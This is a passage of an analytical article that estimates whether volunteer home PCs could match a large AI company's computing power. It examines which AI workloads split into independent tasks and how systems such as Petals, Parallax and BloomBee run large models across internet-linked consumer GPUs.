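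The claim also greatly underestimates the computing power of home PCs. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of American households with a PC at around 115 million. If a quarter of them contributed one machine each, a total of 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s would mean 43 to 87 billion calculations per second per PC. Even a laptop's built-in graphics can usually do several times that.

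Dunnmon and colleagues' own count is far higher. They estimate that Americans have 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with hardware suited to AI: 40 million Macs with Apple's own chips, 20 to 25 million PCs with Nvidia RTX cards, and 10 to 15 million other PCs with a small AI processor. They assume that each machine averages 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A quarter of these machines would then supply 1.3 to 1.5 million H100e, slightly more than Anthropic used. With this better count, the conclusion holds in theory, though the reasoning behind it does not.

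But the average of 150 trillion looks too high. Apple lists 38 trillion operations per second for the AI unit in its M4 chip, and Microsoft requires 40 trillion for its "Copilot+" PCs. If the Macs and the PCs with small AI processors average 40 trillion, the RTX machines would have to average about 400 trillion for the overall average to reach 150 trillion. The RTX 3060, the most common card on Steam in July, does about 100 trillion. If the RTX machines average a more plausible 150 trillion, a quarter of the total falls to about 0.7 million H100e, or 58 percent of Anthropic's figure.

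Home computers compare better on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a machine generates text. If the Macs read 120 GB per second on average, the RTX machines 350 and the others 100, a quarter of all these machines would have as much bandwidth as 1 million H100s. Anthropic's fleet also compares better on bandwidth, because about half of its power probably goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed but well over 80 percent of its memory bandwidth.

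All of these totals are for machines running day and night. At 18 hours a day, the 0.7 million total falls to about 0.5 million. The totals also require 17.5 to 20 million participants in one country, far more than Folding@home had worldwide. A million American machines of this mix, running all day, would supply about 37,000 H100e, or 3 percent of what Anthropic used.

Epoch AI expected Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold during 2026. At a steady rate, it would have doubled by the end of June, when the claim was circulating. So on paper, a quarter of America's suitable machines could have had computing power within a factor of a few of Anthropic's, but no volunteer project has approached that level of participation. A data centre would also get more output from each chip.

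Dunnmon and colleagues propose a different use for the idle machines, in which each computer answers its owner's easier questions and sends the rest to a data centre. Owners wouldn't have to join anything or trust strangers. In their tests, models of up to 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7 percent of single questions. They compare a small model that uses 3.6 billion parameters per token with a large one that uses 22 billion, so the small model needs about a sixth of the computing per question. They estimate that home machines have 35 to 40 percent of the raw speed of American data centres. By that reckoning, home machines could answer more than twice as many questions with the small model as all the data centres could with the large one.

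But this result comes mostly from using a smaller model. The data centres could run that model too, and would then answer at least two and a half times as many questions as the home machines. The result is a good reason to give easy questions to small models, but it doesn't show that households could match a company running the same weights.

### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could replace most of these guesses with a single measurement. A company such as Valve could supply a random sample of people whose graphics cards have at least 16 GB of memory. The researchers would invite, say, 20,000 of them to install a program that runs one fixed open-weight model when the computer is idle, and would pay participants what a real network could afford. For six months they would record how many tokens each card delivered, counting zero for everyone who declined or dropped out.

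The average output per invited owner would reflect willingness to join, hours online, free memory and real speed. If 1 percent joined, the sample would contain about 200 participants, enough to estimate the joining rate to within about 15 percent of its true value. Dividing the average output by that of an H100 running the same model in a data centre would give the average contribution per eligible card in H100 equivalents, counting cards whose owners never join.

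To match Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, the 36 million eligible cards in the middle case would have to contribute an average of about 3.3 percent of an H100 each. Under that case's assumptions about participation, hours and speed, they would contribute about 0.09 percent each, or 1/37 of what is needed.

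## Which AI work splits into independent tasks

Even a household pool with as many chips as Anthropic would need work that its machines could do separately. The volunteers who searched for DES keys had the ideal job, since each machine could search without communicating with the others. AI work ranges from tasks that are almost as easy to divide to tasks that can't be divided at all.

Three questions help to tell them apart:

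1. Does any piece of the work need another piece's result before it can start?
2. How much data has to move for each unit of computing?
3. Can someone check the finished pieces and combine them for much less than it cost to produce them?

Suppose a library wants to translate a million documents of about 1,000 tokens each. No translation depends on another. Each original and its translation total about 8 kilobytes. At the 1,683 tokens per second that Knoop and Holtmann measured on an RTX 5090, one card translates about 100 documents a minute and moves less than a megabyte of data per minute, which any home connection can handle. A thousand such cards would finish the collection in about ten minutes. Combining the results means putting files in a folder. Checking them is harder, because a person or a second model has to read a sample.

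### Amdahl's law

Most jobs mix work that divides with work that doesn't. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the part that doesn't divide limits how much extra machines can help. If s is the share of a job that has to run in sequence and n is the number of machines, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Suppose a job takes ten hours on one machine. Two of those hours, or 20 percent, are sequential, perhaps because one model has to read all the partial results and write a conclusion. The other eight hours of work can be divided perfectly among machines.

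| Machines | Time for the whole job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 2 hours 48 minutes | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | just over 2 hours | 4.98 |

However many machines join, the job never takes less than two hours, so the speedup never exceeds five.

The sequential part also favours whoever has the faster machine. If a pool's cards run at half the speed of a company's chips, the pool needs four hours for the sequential part alone, however many cards it has. The company would finish the whole job in under three hours with ten chips.

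The law assumes that the job has a fixed size, but people with more machines often take on more work. If the divisible part grew tenfold and the sequential part still took two hours, the job would take 82 hours on one machine and the maximum speedup would rise to 41-fold.

### Common kinds of AI work

The table applies the three questions to some typical jobs. It assumes that each machine can hold the whole model.

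| Work | Does a piece wait for another? | Data to move | Checking and combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a large document set | No | Kilobytes per document | Easy to combine; someone has to check a sample |
| Generating synthetic training data | No | Kilobytes per example | Software can check maths and code, but little else |
| Testing a model on many questions | No | Kilobytes per question | An answer key is enough for many tests |
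| Making many attempts at one problem | No | Kilobytes per attempt | Cheap if software can test the answers |
| Searching code for flaws | Rarely | One copy of the code per machine | A working attack confirms a flaw, but nothing confirms that there are none |
| One long chain of reasoning | At every token | Very little | Often only the final answer is checkable |
| Live conversation | Each reply follows the last | Kilobytes per reply | The user judges, and is waiting |
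| An agent working step by step | Each action depends on the last result | Varies with the files it reads | Often only at the end |

Pools have already produced synthetic data, meaning examples that one model writes to train another. In early 2025 the company Prime Intellect released SYNTHETIC-1, two million worked answers that contributors jointly generated with the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues list automated reports and drafts of creative writing as other jobs that can run overnight.

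As in the DES contests, a machine's report that it found nothing is hard to trust. The machine may not have searched the code, or may have run a model too weak to notice a flaw. Flaws that involve several files are also easy to miss if each machine sees only one file.

A pool can serve many live conversations at once because replies depend on each other only within a conversation. A thousand nodes, each with a full copy of a model, can hold tens of thousands of separate conversations, with each conversation running at the speed of the node that handles it.

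### Many attempts at the same problem

A model normally picks each token partly at random, so asking it the same question twice usually gives two different answers. Different machines can therefore attempt the same problem independently. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 92 percent after 250.

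Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in published software, each with tests that show whether a repair works. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one repair passed the tests for 56 percent of the faults. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repaired 43 percent. The experiment needed up to 75,000 attempts, which a pool could hand out as DESCHALL handed out blocks of keys, though this model is far too large for a home graphics card.

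The gains shrink with more attempts. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved after k attempts, c, often follows the curve c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ). Fitting it to the two results above gives a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The fitted curve predicts 27 percent for five attempts, close to the 29.6 percent they measured, and about 65 percent for 1,000 attempts. On this estimate, going from 1 attempt to 250 raises the success rate by 40 points, and going from 250 to 1,000 raises it by 9.

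A company can also make repeated attempts. If a pool could make 10 attempts per problem and a company 1,000, the pool would reach 32 percent on the same curve and the company 65 percent. Ord's rule of thumb also predicts that the side with more computing would lead, but here the size of the lead depends on having a way to recognise a correct answer.

Math word problems often have no automatic way to check an answer. Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a sample of problems from MATH, a standard test. The model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of them with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4 percent with 10,000. But someone without the answer key has to choose among thousands of conflicting answers. The researchers tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the candidates. With either method, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised accuracy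 by less than one percentage point, at most from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

Small models sometimes benefit most, which helps owners of small graphics cards. With the same amount of computing, Llama 3 8B solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better choice. The older Pythia models solved no programming problems even with 10,000 attempts each, so a pool can't make up for a model's missing ability by adding machines.

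### When teams of agents help

An agent is a model that works towards a goal in steps, such as searching the web or running a command, and uses each result to choose the next step. A team of agents can divide a task between them. They exchange text, which ordinary internet links can carry, so the question is whether the task can be divided.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. It tests 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In others, they had a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps.

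| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9 percent for one agent to 63.1 percent for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of about 81 percent. The team's agents could look up news, regulatory filings and other material at the same time, while a single agent worked through them in turn and covered less.

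In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the agents' messages used part of the team's budget.

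Teams also differed in how well they caught mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator that checked the results. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The average team failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Most of the models already exceeded that level on the software repairs. If the threshold holds for newer models, teams will help with fewer tasks as single agents improve. Their formula picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations held out from fitting, but it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores.

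These results compare teams and single agents on equal budgets. A pool adds computing power, so a team with ten times a single agent's budget might recover some of the losses in the table. It still couldn't start the third step of a plan before finishing the second. The software results are rough because each combination covered only 20 repairs.

Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies the same problem in agents that write software. It lists earlier researchers' explanations for why adding agents stops helping, including redundant work, too little variety and growing coordination overhead. Redundancy and lack of variety may be worse in a pool whose members all run the same weights.

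### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers many questions, a program grades the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and strangers' machines can each do a share of it independently.

Prime Intellect tried this in 2025, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe each round of training:

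1. Prime Intellect's own cluster sent the latest weights through relay servers to the contributors' machines.
2. Each machine answered questions in mathematics and programming. A fixed rule chose the questions, so that nobody could pick only easy ones.
3. Trusted machines checked that the answers came from the right model.
4. The cluster collected 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 questions, and used them to update the weights.

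While the cluster worked on one batch of answers, contributors generated the next with slightly outdated weights. In a trial with a much smaller model, using weights up to four rounds old caused no visible harm.

The contributors did about four times as much computing as the cluster, so about a fifth of the work was fixed in one place, much as in the example for Amdahl's law. Outside machines could make such a run about five times as fast as the cluster alone, and going further would require a larger cluster. In one of the two main runs, the cluster took about 22 minutes per round, about as long as the contributors needed to supply enough answers.

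Most of the data flowed to the contributors, who each needed a new 62 GB copy of the weights every round. The 4,096 answers would have totalled only about 160 megabytes of text, even at 10,000 tokens each. Sending the weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would have taken 83 minutes, by which time the cluster would have finished three more rounds. At 16 bits per weight, the model was also too large for any single gaming card, so contributors needed several cards or data-centre chips.

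The gains were small. The trained model scored 78.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 percent for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 percent on a programming test, compared with 66.1 percent. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 83.4 to 81.5 percent. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is stronger evidence that scattered machines can do this work than that the work greatly improves a model.

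Later research has reduced the amount of data sent in each update. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1 percent of a model's weights change in each round, because most of the trainer's tiny adjustments disappear when the weights are rounded to 16 bits. The system therefore sends only the changed weights, without losing any information. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced each transfer 79-fold, from 16 GB to about 200 MB. If the same saving applied to INTELLECT-2's 62 GB, a 100-megabit home connection could receive each update in about a minute.

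Ruan and colleagues tested models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on rented GPUs in up to four regions of the world. Training ran within 9 percent of the speed of an ideal single data centre and produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar as on a reserved cluster. The rented machines had links of 1 to 10 gigabits per second, much faster than most home connections.

Companies use this method too. Ruan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the coding company Cursor. One company controlled the training run, but it spanned three GPU regions because no single region could hold the whole job.

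### Training a model from scratch

Pre-training is harder to spread, because the copies of the model normally have to exchange corrections about as large as the model after every step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters, while a whole step in a data centre takes less than a second. If the model is too large for one card, the machines must also exchange activations within each step. An answer to a training question, by contrast, is a few kilobytes of text that a machine can send when it has finished.

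Avraham and colleagues reduced both kinds of traffic. In their system, machines compress the activations about a hundredfold, and copies of the model average only a small part of their weights, occasionally and in the background. In 2026 they used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The run used 330 contributed machines over 40 days, most with consumer cards, and continued even though machines left 607 times. The pool processed text at 63 percent of the rate of an H100 cluster with the same raw computing power.

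The pool was small, though, with a capacity equivalent to roughly 40 H100s at 16-bit precision. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The estimate of 40 is based on the pool's speed of 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens per trillion calculations of capacity, which implies about 40,000 trillion calculations per second.

In a larger run, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants who could join without permission and leave freely trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. About 17 participants contributed at a time. Each trained a complete copy of the model for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the chips were computing for 94.5 percent of the time. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained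 on nearly twice as much text. But participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few households could afford.

### How much demand splits

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of AI demand divides into independent tasks. The closest figures are narrower. INTELLECT-2's contributors did about 80 percent of the computing in one kind of training. Dunnmon and colleagues' figure for what small models can answer covers single questions, not long, multi-step tasks.

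Different users' requests rarely depend on one another, so almost all demand could in principle be split into independent tasks. The share that suits a pool is smaller, because the model has to fit on a node and the user has to accept that node's speed. That share also depends on whether one counts requests or tokens. Suppose 90 percent of requests are chats that produce 1,000 tokens each, and 10 percent are agent tasks that produce 100,000 each. A pool that handled every chat and no agent tasks would serve 90 percent of requests but produce only about 8 percent of the tokens.

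## Running one large model across the internet

A pool is well suited to independent tasks as long as each node can hold the whole model. The largest open-weight models are far too big for one gaming card, so home machines running one would have to hold different layers and wait for one another's output.

### How many cards it takes

On 6 October 2026 the French company Mistral opened a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model and promised to publish the weights that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral released them on 29 October. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them per token.

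At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 525 GB, so a pool needs at least 22 cards with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, to hold the model once. The actual 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, and takes 26 cards of 24 GB or 39 cards of 16 GB. Those counts leave almost no room for the context stores of conversations in progress, so a working pool would need still more.

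Heavier compression reduces the number of cards needed. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, has versions at about 2 bits per parameter that take 302 to 378 GB, or 13 to 16 cards. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality they lose. For the 4-bit file, Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips.

A public pool would also need permission to serve the model. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may run and adapt it, but offering it to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

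### Why distance sets the speed

Machines that hold successive layers form a chain, and each token passes through the whole chain. Chen and colleagues plan BloomBee's chains with a formula that amounts to this:

time per token = sum over all stages of (computing time + link delay + activation size ÷ bandwidth)

A stage is one machine's block of layers together with the link that follows it. The link delay is how long the shortest message takes to reach the next machine. The last term is the time it takes to push the activations through the link.

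For a single answer, the last term is tiny. In BloomBee's tests with LLaMA-30B, a 2023 Meta model with about 30 billion parameters, each machine sent 416 KB per pass for a group of 32 requests. That is 13 KB per request, which a 100-megabit connection carries in about a millisecond.

The delay is much harder to avoid. Suppose four machines in four cities each hold a quarter of a model's layers, and each link has a delay of 50 milliseconds. The first machine can't start on the next token until the last machine sends back the current one, so every token crosses four links and spends 200 milliseconds in transit. This limits the speed to 5 tokens per second, even if computation took no time. If each machine needs 20 milliseconds to compute its layers, the speed drops to about 3.6 tokens per second.

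If Mistral Large 4 were spread over 26 homes with one card each, the cards would together read about 25 GB of active weights per token, which takes about 25 milliseconds at an RTX 4090's memory bandwidth. The 26 links would add far longer to each token, 520 milliseconds if each has a delay of 20 milliseconds and 1.3 seconds if each has a delay of 50. The pool would therefore produce between 0.75 and 1.8 tokens per second. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 9 to 22 minutes, and a 100,000-token chain of reasoning would take 15 to 37 hours.

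Speed depends more on the number of links than on the number of cards. If every member had four cards in one computer, seven homes would be enough, and at 20 milliseconds per link the transit time would fall to 140 milliseconds per token. Two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each could hold the whole 4-bit file, with a transit time of only 40 milliseconds per token. A few well-equipped members can therefore run a huge model at a bearable speed, but a large group of gamers with ordinary computers can't.

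Long prompts cause a different problem, because the machines have to send activations for every token. They can process all the tokens in one pass, so the network delay counts only once. But at 13 KB per token, a 10,000-token prompt produces 130 MB at each boundary between machines, which takes about 10 seconds to send over a 100-megabit connection and 52 seconds over a 20-megabit upload. Machines can shorten the total time by working on different parts of the prompt at once, as Neale explains in Conffab's recording of his talk on Mesh LLM.

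### Filling the waiting time with other requests

While one user's token is in transit, the machines can process other users' requests. The table extends the four-city example, assuming connections of 100 megabits per second and 20 milliseconds of computing per machine for each group of up to 32 requests.

| Requests in progress | Time per pass | Speed of each answer | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
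| 1 | 283 ms | 3.5 tokens/s | 3.5 tokens/s |
| 32, in one group | 380 ms | 2.6 tokens/s | 84 tokens/s |
| 352, in 11 groups | 380 ms | 2.6 tokens/s | 927 tokens/s |

Total output rises more than 260-fold, but each answer gets slower. Eleven groups is the limit because each group occupies a connection for 33 milliseconds. At that point the connections are busy nearly all the time, while the chips are still idle about two-fifths of the time. With slower uploads of 20 megabits per second, the same chain could never exceed about 190 tokens per second, however many people used it.

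All those requests also need their own context stores on every machine in the chain, so memory may run out before bandwidth does.

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published measurements of communication delay over real links. They split LLaMA-30B across three RTX 5090 cards, with 20 layers on each, and ran 32 requests at a time. In one data centre, communication took 10 milliseconds, or 17.8 percent of the inference time. With the cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it took 58 milliseconds, or 56.6 percent. These shares imply that the timed step lengthened from about 57 to 102 milliseconds.

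Most of the increase probably came from the volume of data. The two links ran at 331 and 76.5 megabits per second, so sending 416 KB takes about 10 milliseconds on the first and 44 on the second. The data for a single request would take less than 2 milliseconds over both links combined. But the three states are close together, and a chain across a continent would add much longer delays that compression can't remove. Chen and colleagues aim BloomBee at offline work because of those delays.

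### Guessing several tokens per trip

The delay applies to each trip around the chain, so speculative decoding can speed up a single answer by producing several tokens per trip. In BloomBee, the small model that drafts the tokens runs on the user's computer.

Suppose the small model drafts eight tokens and the large one accepts four of them on average. In the four-city example, a trip takes 305 milliseconds instead of 283 because it carries more activations, but it yields four tokens instead of one. Generation speeds up from 3.5 to about 13 tokens per second, ignoring the time the small model takes.

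The price is bandwidth. The machines send activations for eight tokens and keep four, so each useful token costs twice as much data, and the most that a busy chain can produce falls by half. Chen and colleagues work out the bandwidth at which speculation stops paying. If one ignores the drafting time and assumes that the large model checks eight tokens as fast as it computes one, their condition simplifies to:

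bandwidth > requests × (drafted − accepted) × activation size ÷ [(accepted − 1) × (link delay + computing time)]

With the numbers above, a single request needs about 2 megabits per second and a group of 32 needs about 63. On a connection with a 20-megabit-per-second upload speed, speculation would help one user but slow down a group of 32.

BloomBee's tests follow this pattern. BloomBee drafts several alternative continuations at once, which raises the threshold further, and a small classifier after the first machine discards the unlikely ones before they cross the internet. The classifier removed 60 percent of the drafted tokens while keeping 96 percent of the acceptance rate. With 32 requests, speculation raised throughput by 12.5 percent in a data centre and by 1 percent at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, it reduced throughput from 95 to 75 tokens per second, and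 BloomBee switches speculation off when the connection is too slow.

Mesh LLM's *Pool GPUs to run larger models* gives the project's own figure of a 38 percent gain in throughput on code, which is often easy to predict.

### Petals and Parallax

Petals showed in 2022 that a large model can run split across computers connected over the internet. It ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second. A person with a single card could otherwise run such a model only by keeping the weights in main memory and copying them to the card for every token. In 2023 the Petals team reported generating answers up to ten times as fast as with that method. The comparison was fair for a hobbyist, but it did not include a data centre.

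The 2026 research both builds on Petals and uses it as a baseline. BloomBee extends Petals' code, and Chen and colleagues ran Petals on their own test machines instead of its volunteer network.

In *Parallax*, Tong and colleagues argue that Petals makes poor use of mixed hardware because each machine picks its layers greedily, with no plan for the whole network. Their scheduler plans in two steps.

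The first step decides which machine holds which layers. It works region by region and scores each possible plan:

score = (number of copies)^α ÷ (computing time + machines per copy × delay per link)

Suppose two large cards can each hold half a model, and four small cards can each hold a quarter. The large cards form one copy as a chain of two machines, and the small cards form another as a chain of four. Using both copies lets the pool serve more people, but it adds delay because the average chain grows from two machines to three. The constant α sets how much an extra copy is worth relative to that delay. The scheduler then moves layers within each chain from slower to faster cards, so that no card slows the others.

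The second step picks a chain of machines for each request. Each machine publishes its current speed and its delay to the others every one or two seconds. The scheduler then finds the quickest path from the first layer to the last, which may combine machines from different copies of the model. The search takes less than 7 milliseconds per request with 256 cards.

Tong and colleagues tested Parallax against an earlier system, HexGen, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Parallax's throughput was 1.58 times as high on average and 3.6 times as high at best, when it completed 0.40 requests per second and HexGen 0.11. HexGen was not a hard baseline to beat, because it fixes its division of the work in advance and partly uses tensor parallelism, which performs poorly over slow links. The test used seven gaming cards that the researchers had provisioned in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10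 milliseconds. They call these machines volunteer nodes, but volunteers' home computers would be a harder test.

### BloomBee's four techniques

BloomBee starts with a planner that assigns layers to machines and leaves out any machine whose slow connection would cost more than its chip adds. For eight machines and 80 layers, it finds the best plan in under a millisecond. Four techniques then reduce the cost of communication:

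- Overlapping splits each group of requests into smaller ones, so that a card computes one while its computer sends another.
- Compression shrinks the activations without losing information. Each number takes up two bytes. The byte that holds its sign and rough size repeats often, and the other looks almost random, so BloomBee separates the two before compressing.
- Offloading moves context stores to the computer's main memory, which frees room for more layers on each card and shortens the chain.
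- Speculative decoding, with the pruning described above, reduces the number of trips.

Chen and colleagues switched the techniques on separately for LLaMA-30B and compared each result with BloomBee running without it.

| Technique | Data centre, 45 gigabits/s | 500 megabits/s | 20 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | no gain | no gain | +39.5% |
| Compression | no gain | no gain | +18.4% |
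| Offloading, output per GPU dollar | +2% | +5% | +82% |
| Speculative decoding | +12.5% | +1% | switched off |

Overlapping and compression together gained 76.3 percent on the slowest connection, more than the sum of their separate gains. Offloading did well there because it needed two cards instead of three, which removed a link and cut the rent by a third.

The researchers created the slower connections by limiting the bandwidth inside one cluster, so the tests show the effect of low bandwidth better than the effect of distance. In the slowest setting, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about 2 per second for each request. Its total was 1.76 times that of Petals and 1.46 times that of Helix, another system for scattered GPUs.

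One test used real long-distance links between a data-centre card in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada. BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second in total, compared with 89 for Petals and 66 for Helix. That is only 21 percent faster than Petals, and each request still advanced at about 3.4 tokens per second.

Without its optimisations, BloomBee reached only 104 tokens per second on three RTX 5090s, even with no internet links involved. Part of the slowness must therefore come from the software, and better engineering could remove that part. But this also makes a lead over Petals weak evidence of how far a pool lags behind a well-tuned data centre.

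### Splitting by layers or by experts

According to its documentation, Mesh LLM runs a model whole on one machine if it fits. Otherwise, it splits the layers across several machines in proportion to their memory. It gives priority to the machines with the shortest delays and excludes any beyond 80 milliseconds.

In early benchmarks from Mesh LLM, a 17 GB model ran at 68 tokens per second on one Mac, 21 when split between two Macs over Wi-Fi, and 12 or 13 across three. Split between Sydney and Queensland, with a round trip of about 20 milliseconds, it ran at 10 to 25. The developers cut the number of exchanges between machines from 558 per token to 8, which at 5 milliseconds per exchange reduces the time spent on them from 2.8 seconds per token to 40 milliseconds.

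The developers have since written a faster splitting engine. In a Hacker News discussion of McKelvey's article, the engine's main author said that two Mac Studios with 384 GB of memory between them ran Qwen 235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, at 16 tokens per second with a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds. The same pair ran GLM 5.2, a newer model, at about 10 tokens per second, with most of its weights cut to about 2 bits. He said splitting works well at the delays found within a city but is "not super fast on global WAN" (worldwide links).

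Mesh LLM's documentation also describes a way to split mixture-of-experts models that requires no traffic between machines. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router activates only a few of them for each token. Every machine gets the parts of the model that all tokens use, the most heavily used experts, and some of the remaining experts, so it can answer requests on its own.

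The drawback is that the router can't use the best expert for a token if it is on another machine, so the answers are not quite the same as the original model's. Mistral Large 4 activates 4 of its 128 experts per token in each such layer, plus a shared one. If a machine held 32 of the 128 and the router used all 128 equally often, the machine would have all four of the right experts only about once in 300 tries. Real routing is much less even, which is why the shared core helps, but Mesh LLM publishes no figure for the loss in quality.

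This method wouldn't make Mistral Large 4 practical to run on ordinary home computers anyway. A 24 GB card can hold less than 4 percent of the 610 GB file, or about five experts per layer if the rest of the model took no space. McKelvey describes splitting its largest models by layers instead.

### When a machine leaves

A long chain stops working whenever one of its machines goes offline. If each of 26 homes is online 90 percent of the time, and outages are independent, all 26 are online at once only 6.5 percent of the time. The pool can keep spare copies of each block of layers in other homes, but this requires more cards.

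| Copies of each block | Cards needed | Time when every block is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 52 | 77% |
| 3 | 78 | 97% |

These figures are optimistic because real failures are correlated, as Lin and Zhang warn. But the spare cards can serve other requests while everyone is online.

Losing a machine in the middle of an answer is worse than starting without it. If each home leaves once a day on average, one of the 26 leaves every 55 minutes, so an answer that takes 22 minutes has about a one-in-three chance of losing a machine before it finishes. That machine's share of the context store is lost too. In Petals, the user's computer resends the activations it has kept to the replacement. At 13 KB per token, a 4,000-token conversation requires 52 MB, which takes about 4 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. The replacement must already have the right weights on its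 disk, because downloading 24 GB at that speed would take 32 minutes.

Parallax handles departing machines mainly through its live measurements. When a machine leaves, it stops publishing its speed, its entries expire, and the scheduler sends new requests elsewhere. If no remaining machine holds some of the layers, or the load becomes too uneven, the scheduler recalculates the whole allocation, which takes less than 10 milliseconds for 256 cards. Only the machines assigned new layers then have to reload weights.

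According to the Mesh LLM project, its software replaces dead hosts within 60 seconds. The engine's author says that when a machine drops out of a split model, the program works out a new chain of machines and retries the request automatically. A retry loses little work on a short answer, but a reasoning task that had been running for hours could lose most of its progress if the program has to start it over.

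### Small tests and trillion-parameter models

Published tests have mostly used models much smaller or older than the ones a pool would want to run.

| System | Model | Parameters | Machines and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM | 176 billion | Consumer cards over the internet |
| Parallax | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7 cards in data centres, about 10 ms apart |
| BloomBee | LLaMA-30B | about 30 billion | 3 cards in California, New Jersey and Canada |
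| BloomBee | LLaMA-65B | about 65 billion | 8 cards in one cluster, with slowed links |
| Mesh LLM | Qwen 235B | 235 billion, 22 billion active | 2 Macs in a home lab, simulated 5 ms |

Mistral Large 4 has 4.5 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but Lautier ranks it fifth among open-weight models on a general index of ability.

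The difference in model size affects the length of the chain more than the amount of computing. Mixture-of-experts models do modest work per token for their size, so a 1-trillion-parameter model needs only about twice as much computing per token as Qwen 235B. But it needs far more memory, so a chain of home cards has to be longer to hold it.

Researchers could test this by recruiting owners of about 80 graphics cards with 24 GB each, in separate homes with ordinary connections, and splitting the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 across the cards with three copies of every block. For a month, they would send the pool a recorded set of requests, sometimes one at a time and sometimes hundreds at once, with short and long prompts. They would record the speed of each answer, the total output, the share of answers that finished and the electricity used. For comparison, four B200 chips in a data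 centre would run the same 4-bit version on the same requests.

The formula predicts fewer than two tokens per second for each answer without speculative decoding, so the uncertain results are the total output and the share of answers that finish. To test whether splitting is worthwhile, the same 80 cards could each run a whole copy of a smaller model, such as the 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. If those copies together completed more of the test jobs correctly in a month than the one large model did, owners of such cards would do better not to split models.

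## Why a data centre gets more output from a chip

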